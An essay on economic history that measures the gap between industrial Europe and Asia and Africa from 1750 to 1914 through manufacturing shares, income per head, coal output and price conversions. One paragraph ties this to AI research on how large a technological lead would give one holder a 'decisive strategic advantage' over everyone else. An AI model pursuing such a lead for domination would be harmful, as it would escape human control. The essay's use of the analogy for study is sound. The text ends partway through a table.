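# Measuring the nineteenth-century power gap between industrial Europe and Asia and Africa

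## What is being compared, and by what measures

Between about 1750 and 1914 the industrial states of western Europe moved far ahead of the societies of Asia and Africa in manufacturing, income, public revenue and military strength. By the end of the period European governments ruled nearly all of Africa and much of Asia. The power gap between two societies is the difference in their ability to impose their will by force or economic pressure. No single figure measures it, so historians measure what should contribute to it (cloth and iron output, income, taxes, guns) and what should result from it (territory, victories, deaths on each side). Estimates of how large the gap was and how quickly it opened vary with the measure used.

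### The societies and the period

The European side consists mainly of Britain, France and Germany. The Asian and African side consists of China under the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912; India, first under the states that replaced the Mughal Empire as it broke up and later under British rule; the Ottoman Empire, which in 1750 governed Anatolia, the Balkans and much of the Middle East; and African states such as Ethiopia, the Zulu kingdom and Asante, in what is now Ghana. The United States, Russia and Japan are included for comparison. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, identifies Japan as the only power in 1914, apart from Europe's offshoot the United States, that would dare to confront European armies and navies.

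In 1750 the Qing empire was close to its greatest extent, and European power in Asia and Africa rested mostly on ships, forts and trading posts. The British East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, gained control of Bengal after 1757 and of most of India by the 1850s. The British crown took over in 1858. Over the same decades steam power and mechanised spinning spread from Britain to the Continent. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and again with French help in 1856–60, each time forcing it to open more ports to foreign trade. The Ottoman Empire lost most of its Balkan lands and fell deep into debt to European lenders. From about 1880 European states divided Africa among themselves, though Ethiopia kept its independence by beating an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan, which had rebuilt its state and army after 1868, defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

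Several of these units are awkward to compare. Germany did not exist as a state until 1871, so a figure for "Germany" in 1800 combines many separate territories. After the conquest, Indian taxes paid for an army that Britain used elsewhere in Asia, so India belongs on the poorer side when comparing incomes but partly on the stronger side when comparing armies. China is so large that an average for the whole empire hides regions that resembled western Europe. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, therefore compare Britain and the Netherlands with the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, which had about as many people as France in 1600. They cite work that puts income per head there in the 1820s about 75 per cent above the Chinese average, so the choice of region can change the result a good deal.

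### Three questions

Accounts of the period often merge three questions that need separate answers: how large the gap was at a given date, how suddenly it opened, and whether it was enough to decide wars.

A large gap can open gradually. Suppose two societies begin with equal income per head, and one grows by 1 per cent a year while the other does not grow. Nobody would notice much change in a single year, but over the 164 years from 1750 to 1914 the ratio between their incomes would reach about five to one. At 3 per cent growth, the same ratio would take only 55 years, leaving the poorer society a third of the time to copy weapons, hire foreign instructors or reform its taxes.

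Economic historians have argued for a generation about the timing of the Great Divergence, the process by which incomes in north-western Europe and its settler offshoots rose far above those in the rest of the world. The definition allows for different dates. *Public Finance in China and Britain in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Vries 2012) places the divergence in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Historians of the "California School" held that the richest parts of Asia still matched the richest parts of Europe around 1800, while Broadberry and Zhai date the start to about 1700.

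Territory raises the same difficulty. Hoffman puts the share of the world's land under European control at 84 per cent in 1914 and 35 per cent in 1800, when industrialisation had scarcely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. If that is right, industrialisation cannot explain how Europeans came to control the first third of the world's land. The figures include Europe itself (8 per cent), the Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States, and they count a square mile of Siberia the same as a square mile of Bengal. They come from an earlier historian, D. K. Fieldhouse, who gave no source for them. When Hoffman redid the calculation, he got 83 to 84.4 per cent for 1914 but 36 to 51 per cent for 1800, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled. He still used 35 per cent, which makes European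 territory in 1800 about two-fifths of its 1914 total. The top of his range makes it three-fifths, so the choice of figure for 1800 mainly affects how quickly Europe seems to have gained its lead.

Whether the gap decided wars is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it invites circular reasoning. If the winner of a war is by definition the more powerful side, then the more powerful side always wins. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, calls this the exercise fallacy. He treats power as a capacity, to be thought of as a probability of prevailing. Few people would conclude from the Vietnam War that North Vietnam was the stronger country. This circularity can be avoided by measuring strength separately from the fighting and then seeing how often the stronger side won.

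The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted the outcomes of 196 wars over two centuries. According to The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009), a magazine essay that summarises his results, the side with the advantage in military strength and population won 71 per cent of the time. When the weaker side used guerrilla war or something like it against a conventional army, it won almost 64 per cent of the conflicts. This is good evidence that superior strength makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. It is weaker evidence about the nineteenth century, since the count mixes colonial conquests with the wars that ended colonial rule. The measure of strength also includes population, on which Qing China would rank above any European state, whatever the quality of its guns.

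People who study AI care about these numbers because industrialisation is one of the few well-documented cases in which some societies gained a large technological lead over others. They want to know how large a lead in AI would have to be, and how quickly it would have to open, for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. The extreme case is a lead large enough for complete world domination, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

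### Totals, averages and shares

A country's total output is its population multiplied by its output per head, so one country can have a higher total output than another but a lower output per head. In an invented example, a country of 300 million people with an output of $600 per head produces $180 billion a year, and a country of 30 million people with an output of $3,000 per head produces $90 billion. The larger country has twice the total output but one-fifth the output per head.

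Which measure matters for power depends partly on how much people must consume to stay alive. Angus Maddison's estimates of world income are the starting point for most later work. Broadberry and Zhai explain that he set many of his early figures at or near $400 a head per year in 1990 prices, the level at which most people can afford only the barest necessities. If $400 a head is subtracted from the incomes of the two invented countries, the large one has $60 billion left and the small one $78 billion, so the order reverses. Only the part of this surplus that a government manages to collect is available for armies.

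In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues similarly about the present day that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading, and that a better measure subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets, which exposes weaknesses in countries such as China. There is still a case for totals, because a large population can replace its losses and carry on after defeats that would finish a small state, and an invader needs more men to hold more ground.

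Income comparisons also need a common unit of money. Market exchange rates mostly follow the prices of goods that cross borders. They don't reflect the prices of the food, housing and labour that people buy at home, which usually cost less in poor countries. Purchasing power parity converts currencies so that equal sums buy equal amounts of goods in each country. To calculate it, a historian prices the same basket of goods in both places and uses the ratio of the two prices as the exchange rate. If the basket costs 10 silver coins in one country and 25 in the other, a worker who earns 10 coins in the first is as well off as one who earns 25 in the second.

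The choice of unit can greatly change the size of the measured gap. Stephen Broadberry estimates that English wages around 1600 were three times those of the Yangzi Delta when measured in silver, but only 15 per cent higher when measured in the wheat they could buy. Many long-run series use 1990 international dollars, each with the purchasing power that a US dollar had in 1990. This unit is convenient, but it applies late twentieth-century prices to people who bought almost none of the same goods.

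The better conversion depends on which aspect of power is being compared. A government feeds and pays its own soldiers at local prices, so purchasing power parity is the better guide to the size of army it can keep. It buys foreign cannon and steamships at foreign prices, so the market exchange rate is more useful for those purchases. A poor state could therefore keep a large army but struggle to afford modern equipment.

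Shares can also mislead, because a country's share of world output can fall while its own output stays the same. Suppose a country makes 30 of the world's 100 units of goods, a share of 30 per cent. A century later, other countries have built factories and the world makes 200 units, while this country still makes 30. Its share has halved to 15 per cent, although it produces as much as before. If its population grew by half in the meantime, output per head fell by a third, and people there have fewer domestically made goods each. The share is 15 per cent with or without that population growth, so it does not show whether output per head fell.

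Merchants and Mechanics' *More on the Division of the World* (2017), a blog essay on economic history, gives regional growth rates for income per head. Growth was faster in every region after 1820 than before, but it sped up much more in western Europe, so the other regions fell behind without getting poorer. Manufacturing may have followed a different pattern. Macmillan's *National and International Variations*, a textbook feature, reprints the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, indexed to Britain in 1900 as 100. China and India start close to the European countries in 1750 and lose more than half of their own level by 1913. If Bairoch's estimates are sound, manufacturing output per head in the two countries fell in absolute terms as well as relative to Europe.

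### From output to the battlefield

The measures run roughly from economic production to military results: manufacturing output, income (which also includes farming and services), the money a state can raise, the weapons that money can buy, and losses in battle. RAND's *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a study of how to assess modern states, uses a similar framework of national resources, national performance and military capability.

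A gap at one step need not be the same size at the next, and it may even change direction. If the larger of the two invented countries collects 3 per cent of its income in taxes and the smaller one 12 per cent, their revenues are $5.4 billion and $10.8 billion, so the country with half the income has twice the money to spend. But if the war takes place on the large country's soil, and the small country, which has its own coasts and neighbours to watch, can spend only a quarter of its revenue on the expedition, it has $2.7 billion against the large country's $5.4 billion. The small country then needs better weapons, better troops or local allies.

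A country's government largely determines how effectively it turns material resources into power. An overview of the major Asia-Pacific countries from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) attributes this effectiveness to national performance, which includes relations between state and society and the capacity for rational strategy. Suri goes further in *State Finance and National Power*, arguing that the better-endowed side has lost about as often as it has won. His examples include Britain's repeated victories over the richer empires of Spain and France, and the rise of Japan beside a much larger China.

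Suri's cases count against measuring power by the size of an economy, but they are compatible with measuring it by income per head. France and China had the larger economies. On Broadberry and Zhai's figures, however, north-western Europe pulled ahead of the rest of the continent, including France and Spain, in income per head from around 1500, led first by the Netherlands and later by Britain. On the same figures, Japan overtook China as a whole during the eighteenth century, although the Yangzi Delta stayed ahead of Japan until after 1868. Suri's cases are also hand-picked, so they cannot show how often the better-endowed side loses.

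Military spending is also a flawed measure of armed strength because, as Kitchen points out, it records the resources put into an army rather than the force they produce. Cost overruns, pensions and corrupt contracts raise the figure without adding usable guns, and a year's budget leaves out the ships and forts that earlier budgets paid for.

Counting weapons measures fighting power more directly, but it leaves out the people who use them. Hoffman defines military technology to include supply, drill, tactics and administration, because he thinks studying weapons alone would be like studying computers without software. These elements did not advance together. He cites work by the historian Tonio Andrade suggesting that by 1700 European warships were probably more effective than Chinese junks, while European infantry drill was no better than Chinese. A single number for the military gap in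 1700 would have to average a European lead at sea with rough equality in infantry drill.

Battle losses come last in the order and are the closest to a direct observation of the gap. A casualty ratio is one side's losses divided by the other's, and it reflects everything that affected the two armies that day, including terrain, surprise and generalship. It also covers only battles that took place, and Europeans fought few in the African interior before the nineteenth century because tropical disease kept most of them out.

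## Shares of world manufacturing and industrial output per head

Comparisons of European and Asian manufacturing before 1914 usually derive from one article, Paul Bairoch's "International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980" (*The Journal of European Economic History*, No. 2, 1982). Bairoch estimated each country's manufacturing share, which is its percentage of the world's manufactured goods, and its industrial output per head. Both measures include handicrafts as well as factory goods, so they count cloth from a handloom weaver in Bengal as well as cloth from a cotton mill in Lancashire.

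Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a textbook feature, reprints the shares. In per cent, and in order of their size in 1750, they are:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
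| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |

China and South Asia together made 57.3 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 7.9 per cent in 1900. Europe's share rose by 38.8 percentage points over the same period, with 25.1 points of the rise between 1800 and 1860. Britain's share peaked at 22.9 per cent in 1880 and then fell as the United States and Germany gained share, although British output was still growing. The estimates group Africa with Latin America and the rest of Asia. These regions together made 15.7 per cent of the total in 1750 and 3.1 per cent in 1900.

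The index of output per head (Britain in 1900 = 100), also in Macmillan, runs to 1913. "Britain" here includes Ireland.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 25 | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| France | 9 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 39 | 59 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| India | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
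| Russia | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 |

Britain and India stood at 10 and 7 in 1750, a gap smaller than the one between Britain and its own American colonies.

### How such figures are built

Macmillan reprints Bairoch's results without showing how he calculated them, but the available evidence limits the methods he could have used. For Britain in 1880, a historian can start from factory returns, mine records and customs books. Nobody collected production statistics for the whole of China or India in 1750, so an estimate has to work back from what people probably used.

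Historians usually start with a population figure and multiply it by an assumed yearly consumption of cloth, iron, pottery and tools per person. They subtract imports and add exports to get production, then use prices to convert yards of cloth and pounds of iron into a single sum. Dividing that sum by the population gives output per head, which they index to the British figure for 1900. Dividing the same sum by the world total gives the country's share.

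In estimates of Asia's eighteenth-century manufacturing output, the least reliable input is consumption per person, which is close to a guess. Population is better known, though estimates for China in 1750 differ by tens of millions. Exports by sea are the most reliable input, because European trading companies recorded the cloth they shipped, but they were a small part of output.

Such guesses tend to make poor societies look alike. Most of the countries in Bairoch's index stand between 6 and 10 in 1750. This may be because pre-industrial households everywhere owned about the same few manufactured goods, or because the estimates for poorly documented countries began from similar assumptions about goods such as clothes and pots. The similar figures for Britain and India in 1750 are therefore weak evidence that their industrial output per head was similar.

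Estimates of British growth, and so of Britain's lead over Asia, also depend on which year's prices are used, because machines lowered the prices of some goods much more than others. Suppose a country first makes 10 rolls of cloth and 10 tools a year, and later 100 rolls and 20 tools, while the price of a roll drops from one tool to a fifth of a tool. At the old prices, output has risen sixfold, from 20 to 120. At the new prices, it has risen a little over threefold, from 12 to 40. Neither choice of prices is uniquely correct.

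Bairoch's figures for Britain can be compared with an index of industrial production in Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, a collection of statistics for students. The index rises about tenfold between 1801–14 and 1885–94. Bairoch's output per head, multiplied by the population of the time, rises about twelvefold between 1800 and 1880, which is reasonably close. There is no comparable production index for China and India in the same decades.

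Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* calls Bairoch's data "far from perfect" but accepts that they reflect basic trends. The data seem reliable on the direction of change, but less clearly so on the size of the gap at any one date or the starting point in 1750.

### Decline in Asia and growth elsewhere

The two tables contain enough information to calculate world manufacturing totals, which show how much of the fall in Asia's share came from a decline in Asian output and how much from growth elsewhere.

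If British output in 1900 is set at 100 units, world output was 541 units, since Britain's share was 18.5 per cent. In 1750 Britain and Ireland had about 10 million people, against 41.5 million at the census of 1901, and output per head was a tenth of its 1900 level. British output in 1750 was therefore about 2.4 units, or 1.9 per cent of a world total of about 127. The same calculation for China, with some 220 million people and output per head at 8 per cent of Britain's 1900 level, gives a world total of 129 units in 1750.

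World manufacturing therefore grew a little more than fourfold between 1750 and 1900. China's output fell by a fifth, from about 42 units to 34, and India's fell by 70 per cent, from 31 to 9. (India's figures are based on the share for South Asia, which is close enough for this purpose.) If both countries had maintained their 1750 output, China's share of the world total would still have fallen to about 7.6 per cent and India's to about 5.5 per cent. Growth elsewhere accounts for about 25 of the 27 percentage points that China lost and 19 of the 23 that India lost, but India still ended with less than a third of the share that constant output would have given it.

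The same method shows when the losses occurred:

- China made about 44 units in 1860, slightly more than in 1750, so its fall from 32.8 to 19.7 per cent involved no loss of output at all. The loss came afterwards.
- India made about 19 units in 1860 and only 9 in 1880. It then stayed at about 9 until 1900.

Output per head fell further than these totals suggest, because both populations grew. China had perhaps 400 million people by 1900.

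These totals are rough. Because of rounding in the tables alone, China's output could have fallen by between about 13 and 26 per cent over the whole period. Grübler's *Industrialization as a Historical Phenomenon* (1995), which uses updated versions of Bairoch's estimates, puts world industrial output at about 100 times its 1750 level and 40 times its level a century before. These multiples imply that output grew by a factor of only 2.5 between 1750 and roughly 1890, compared with about 3.3 in the calculation above. If the lower figure is right and the shares are unchanged, China's output fell by about 40 per cent instead of 20. However, Grübler's multiples are round numbers, and his annual growth rate of 3.5 per cent for the later century compounds to a factor of 31, which would imply earlier growth by a factor of 3.2. India's decline is large on any of these assumptions.

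### Was the ratio of Britain to India 100 to 1?

Bairoch's index of industrial output per head puts Britain at 100 and India at 1 in 1900. The index has no decimals, so India's 1 can stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5. British output per head could therefore have been anywhere from about 67 to 200 times India's.

Because of the same problem, the indices can't show whether India caught up a good deal or hardly at all between 1900 and 1913. The printed figures for 1913 are 115 and 2, a ratio of 58, which would mean that the gap had halved in thirteen years. But a printed 2 covers 1.5 to 2.5, so the ratio in 1913 lay between 46 and 77, which overlaps the range for 1900.

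Bairoch gives the shares to one decimal place, which allows a better estimate of the gap in industrial output per head. Britain's share in 1900 was 10.9 times South Asia's, and the censuses of 1901 counted about 294 million people in British India, 7.1 times the population of the United Kingdom. Output per head was therefore about 77 times as high in Britain, which puts the Indian index at 1.3 if Britain's is 100. The ratio is a few points lower if Bairoch's South Asia excludes Burma, which was then part of British India. So "about 75 to 1" represents his estimates better than "100 to 1", but it is only as reliable as those estimates. The gap in income per head was much smaller, since most people in both India and China worked on the land.

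### Did India and China lose their industries?

Historians call the decline in India deindustrialization. The word can mean a fall in total manufacturing output, in output per head, or in the share of workers employed in manufacturing, and one can fall without the others. By Bairoch's figures, total output and output per head both fell in India, while in China the fall was mainly in output per head.

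Evidence beyond Bairoch's also supports the case for Indian deindustrialization. The price of cloth fell as British spinning and weaving became far more productive and ocean freight became cheaper. British mills first took India's export markets and then much of its home market. Spinners probably suffered more than weavers, because handloom weavers could buy cheap machine-made yarn and keep working.

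Other explanations have different consequences for Indian incomes. If high prices for crops such as indigo and raw cotton drew workers out of the crafts, India could have lost industry while growing richer, at least for a time. If Indian workshops became less productive, wages and incomes would have fallen along with output. Cheap imports also meant that Indians could make less cloth and still wear as much. Industrial output per head measures what a country can produce, which matters for power, but it is only an indirect measure of how its people lived.

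Clarence-Smith (2018), in *The Industrialization of the Developing World and Its Impact on Labour Relations*, calls the deindustrialization of the developing world "a myth". He argues that from the 1840s to the 1940s, modern manufacturing there went well beyond replacing imported consumer goods and included modernised handicrafts, export processing and some light machinery.

The two positions differ partly over what to count, since new mills and workshops can multiply while a much larger body of old crafts shrinks. But they conflict directly over the years 1860 to 1880, when Indian output fell by half according to Bairoch's figures. A fall that large would mean that a very large number of artisans lost all or most of their trade within a generation. Census counts of artisans cannot test this, because British India held its first full simultaneous census in 1881, just after the supposed collapse.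 Later censuses can show only whether the crafts kept shrinking from then on, when Bairoch's total is flat.

Indian manufacturing per head probably fell sharply between 1750 and 1900, given the price of British cloth and the scale of imports. The exact size of the fall is much less certain, especially the estimated halving after 1860. The evidence for a decline in China is weaker still. The estimated fall in China's total output is small and begins only after 1860, and much of it could come from error in the population figures.

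### Manufacturing outside the core after 1870

From 1870 there is better evidence. Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson (2012), in *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007*, collected manufacturing output for as many countries as the records allow, 31 of them for 1870–89 and 41 for 1890–1913. They fitted a steady growth rate to each country's series and averaged the rates by region. These are the results before the First World War, in per cent a year:

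| | 1870–89 | 1890–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany and United States | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Asia | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Middle East and North Africa (Turkey only) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Latin America | 6.3 | 4.4 |

On these figures, Asian manufacturing fell further behind until about 1890 and then began to catch up. After 1890, manufacturing grew 7.8 per cent a year in China and 5.3 per cent in Japan. Bénétrix and colleagues found no data for sub-Saharan Africa before 1914.

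The Asian average needs care because it gives Siam (now Thailand) the same weight as India, and because more countries enter the sample after 1890, including fast-growing China and Korea. Only Japan, India, Indonesia and Siam have figures for both periods, and their average growth rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, less than half the apparent acceleration. Japan accounts for much of that rise. Without it, India, Indonesia and Siam averaged about 1 per cent a year before 1890 and a little under 2 per cent after. Bénétrix and colleagues warn that growth was probably lower where data are missing, since a poor country had little reason to compile industrial statistics before it had industry.

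Growth of 7.8 per cent a year in China is hard to reconcile with Bairoch's Chinese index, which is 3 in both 1900 and 1913. The most likely explanation is that the newer series mainly measures modern factories, which were a tiny part of Chinese manufacturing. If they made 2 per cent of it in 1900, thirteen years of growth at 7.8 per cent would have made their output 2.7 times as large. That would have added only about 3 per cent to the national total, too little to show in an index without decimals.

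Europe's apparent lead also depends on whether the count includes handicrafts. A separate table in the Modern History Sourcebook puts Britain's share of world manufacturing at 31.8 per cent in 1870, whereas in Bairoch's table Britain's share peaks at 22.9 per cent in 1880. In the Sourcebook's table, all the countries outside Europe and North America, together with some smaller European ones, made at most 11.0 per cent in 1870. (The page prints this figure beside India, but the other entries for 1870 add up to 89.0, so it must be the remainder for all countries not listed.) In Bairoch's table, China alone made 12.5 per cent in 1880. The Sourcebook's figures probably leave out most handicraft work. If so, they are the better guide to where factory production was concentrated, and Bairoch's are the better guide to manufacturing as a whole.

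### Cloth, coal and steel

A country's share of world manufacturing is an imperfect measure of its military power because it counts cloth and ironwork of the same value equally. Cloth was the typical manufactured good for most of this period, and it added to military strength only indirectly, through sales, taxes on the trade, and the training of mechanics who might later make other machines.

A country's share of world manufacturing was a poor guide to its military power in the Opium Wars. In 1860 China made 19.7 per cent of the world's manufactured goods and Britain 19.9 per cent, yet that October a British and French force occupied Beijing. During the First Opium War, twenty years earlier, China's share was almost certainly larger than Britain's. Output per head is a better guide, since Britain's was about 16 times China's in 1860.

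Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905 fit these measures less well. In 1900 Japan's share of world manufacturing was 2.4 per cent, against 6.2 for China and 8.8 for Russia. Bairoch's shares and a Japanese population of about 44 million imply a per-head index of about 12 for Japan, compared with China's 3 and Russia's 15. Output per head is therefore consistent with the victory over China, but Japan was behind Russia on both measures.

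Bairoch also estimated that by the 1850s Britain made about two-thirds of the world's output in what he called "new technology industries", the mechanised branches. Britain's lead in the industries that could produce steam engines and iron ships was therefore far larger than its 19.9 per cent share of all manufacturing suggests. Even if all of Britain's output had come from these industries, they would have made about 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, so at least 70 per cent still came from older methods.

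Coal is a rough guide to this part of industry, because it drove the steam engines and smelted the iron. The Modern History Sourcebook gives average yearly output, in millions of tonnes and with lignite included:

| | 1820–4 | 1860–4 | 1900–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 17.7 | 86.3 | 230.4 |
| Germany | 1.2 | 20.8 | 157.3 |
| France | 1.1 | 10.0 | 33.0 |
| Russia | – | 0.04 | 17.3 |

Germany's coal output was 24 per cent of Britain's in the early 1860s and 68 per cent in the early 1900s. This closely matches Bairoch's table, which puts its manufacturing at 25 per cent of Britain's in 1860 and 71 per cent in 1900. The two measures differ widely for Russia, which made 48 per cent as many manufactured goods as Britain in 1900 but mined less than 8 per cent as much coal. Russia had a large peasant population making its own cloth and tools, which raised its manufacturing total but added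 little to its supply of rails or guns. France also looks much weaker by coal than by manufacturing (14 per cent of Britain's against 37), partly because it imported coal and Britain exported it.

A tonne of coal burned in an engine could do roughly as much work as two to three labourers did in a year. The coal held about 8,000 kilowatt-hours of heat, and an engine that turned 5 per cent of this into motion delivered 400 kilowatt-hours. A labourer who did half a kilowatt-hour of work a day for 300 days delivered 150. If even a tenth of British coal in 1900–4 went into such engines, they did the work of about 60 million labourers, in a country of 42 million people. Most Chinese and Indian workshops still ran on human and animal muscle, with some water power.

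For iron and steel in Asia, the opening dates of large modern works are easier to compare than tonnages. China's first, at Hanyang, began smelting in 1894. Japan's Yawata works followed in 1901, and the Tata company made its first steel in India in 1912. Grübler's scheme of industrial phases, which he calls crude, places Japan on the rim of the age of heavy engineering, among the countries starting to catch up, and China and India in the periphery. By the time Hanyang opened, British and German makers had been producing cheap steel for about three decades. The rails, warships and artillery of the period depended on it, which is why composite indices of national power usually include steel output.

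## Income per head in Europe, Asia and Africa

The gap is much smaller in GDP per head than in Bairoch's index of industrial output. In Angus Maddison's last published estimates, from 2010, average income in Britain in 1913 was about nine times the Chinese level, seven times the Indian and four times the Turkish.

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre in the Netherlands now maintains Maddison's data. Its latest release, the *Maddison Project Database 2023*, covers 169 countries but uses a newer price base. Maddison's own figures are in 1990 international dollars, as are the series that Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors have built from records of the time, so the two are easy to compare. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018) estimated Chinese income back to the year 980 and compared it with earlier work on India, Japan and Europe. Broadberry,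 Guan and Li (2021) corrected the Chinese series.

British GDP per head was the following multiple of GDP per head elsewhere:

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1820 | 1850 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (Broadberry and colleagues) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 | – | – |
| China (Maddison) | 2.1 | – | – | 2.8 | – | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| India (Broadberry and colleagues) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | – | 5.4 | – | – |
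| India (Maddison) | 2.3 | – | – | 3.2 | – | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Turkey (Maddison) | – | – | – | 2.7 | – | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Africa (Maddison) | 3.0 | – | – | 4.1 | – | 6.4 | 7.7 |

"Turkey" here means the Ottoman lands that later became the Turkish republic. Its gap is the smallest in the table and hardly widened after 1870, because on Maddison's figures Turkish income grew by 0.9 per cent a year, almost as fast as British income. The Ottoman Empire lost most of its remaining Balkan territory in the same decades.

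The two sets of figures roughly agree on India. They differ on China in 1820 mainly because Maddison's figure for Britain includes Ireland. Ireland then had about a third of the United Kingdom's people, and the two British figures ($1,706 with Ireland, $2,133 without) imply an Irish income per head of about $850.

The difference in 1700 is more important. Maddison assumed that Chinese income stayed at $600 a head for centuries, so in his figures the whole gap comes from British growth. In the newer series Chinese income was about $1,030 in 1700 and fell to $600 by 1850. Over those 150 years British income rose by a factor of 1.9 and Chinese income fell by a factor of 1.7, so the Chinese decline accounts for nearly half of the widening. It accounts for about four-fifths of the widening between 1700 and 1750.

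China's total output rose by about 74 per cent between 1700 and 1840, but its population tripled, from 138 million to 412 million, and farmland did not keep up. By 1840 the Qing emperor therefore ruled a larger economy with much less to spare per person.

### Rebuilding GDP without national accounts

No government of the period calculated GDP, so historians reconstruct it from other records, and Britain has the best ones. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, describes how he and his colleagues multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield, using manorial accounts, the inventories of dead farmers' estates and farm account books. They estimated industrial output from customs and production records, trade and transport from the volume of goods sold and the tonnage of shipping, and government from its revenue. They took the weight of each sector from an input-output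 table for 1841.

Where farm records are poor, historians can work from wages and prices instead. The method starts from what people ate:

- Farm output = *r* × *c* × *N*, where *N* is population, *c* is consumption of farm goods per head, and *r* is the ratio of production to consumption. A country that imports food has an *r* below 1.
- Consumption per head depends on the real price of food, the real price of other goods and real income, for which historians use wages. Broadberry and Zhai use elasticities of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, taken from work on Japan.
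- Total output = farm output ÷ (1 − the non-farm share), with the share of people living in towns as a guide to the non-farm share.

If real wages fall by 10 per cent, food becomes 10 per cent dearer and the non-farm share drops from 25 to 20 per cent, estimated food consumption per head falls by about 5 per cent and total output per head by about 11 per cent. More than half of the fall in output comes from the change in the non-farm share, so an error in counting townspeople can matter more than an error in wages. The amount of manufacturing in villages also matters, because the urban share misses it.

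Broadberry and his co-authors used this method for India. They have an estimate for every decade from 1800 but only one for every half-century before that, and the earlier ones are based largely on a Mughal survey of 1595 and the records of the European trading companies. Broadberry, Guan and Li explain in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (2017), the working-paper version of their study, that Chinese wage records before the nineteenth century are too patchy for this method, so they estimated output directly from land and yields.

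The estimate of Chinese GDP in 1840 starts with 296.5 billion jin of grain (a jin is about 0.6 kilograms) at 0.0104 taels of silver per jin, or 3,087 million taels. Subtracting 15 per cent for seed and other inputs, then adding other crops, livestock, forestry and fishing, brings farming to 3,558 million taels. Dividing this by farming's assumed share of the economy, 66.1 per cent, gives a GDP of about 5,380 million taels, or 13 taels per head. That share comes from an estimate for the 1880s, so the non-farming third of GDP in 1840 depends on proportions from forty years later. The figures for earlier years come from projecting the 1840 total backwards with indices of farm output, industry and services.

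Broadberry and colleagues give their own data on Qing GDP per head the top grade, meaning an error of less than 5 per cent. That seems optimistic, because Xu Yi and co-authors, working back from an estimate for 1933, arrived at $472 for China in 1850, about a fifth below the $600 of the newer series. With their figure, the British lead that year is 6.3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

### One gap at two sets of prices

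In 1840 British GDP per head was £27.07 and Chinese GDP per head was 13.05 taels. By weight of silver, a pound was worth 3.20 taels, so the Chinese figure converts to £4.08 and the British lead is 6.6 to 1. Broadberry and colleagues compared the prices of seven goods in the two countries and found that £1 bought about as much in Britain as 2.03 taels did in China. At that rate Chinese GDP per head was worth £6.43, and the lead falls to 4.2 to 1.

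Neither rate applies to every good, and the gap was much smaller for feeding soldiers than for casting cannon. In 1840, British income per head could buy 2.7 times as much wheat as Chinese income per head, 3.8 times as much cotton cloth and nearly 22 times as much bar iron. The ratio for iron is so high because iron cost more than three times as much silver in China as in Britain.

Iron also has a large effect on the average, although it makes up less than 5 per cent of the basket. Without it, purchasing power parity would be about 1.62 taels to the pound and the British lead 3.4 to 1. Broadberry and colleagues remark that goods other than food had a parity close to the silver rate, as one would expect of tradable goods. But the basket contains only two such goods, cloth and iron. Cloth was much cheaper in China and iron much more expensive, and their average happens to fall near the silver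 rate.

A series in 1990 dollars is extended back to 1700 using growth rates, so an error in those rates or in the 1990 prices shifts every earlier figure. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares the biases that three price benchmarks introduce into estimates for the years before 1940. The newer series is less affected by such errors for China, because its 1840 comparison used prices from that time.

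### Which China and which Europe

China had 138 million people in 1700, against about 6 million in Great Britain and 2 million in the Netherlands. To compare like with like, Broadberry and his co-authors assume that income in the leading Chinese region was always 1.75 times the national average, as it was in the Yangzi Delta in the 1820s. Applying that ratio to the corrected series gives these multiples:

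| | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain ÷ all China | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
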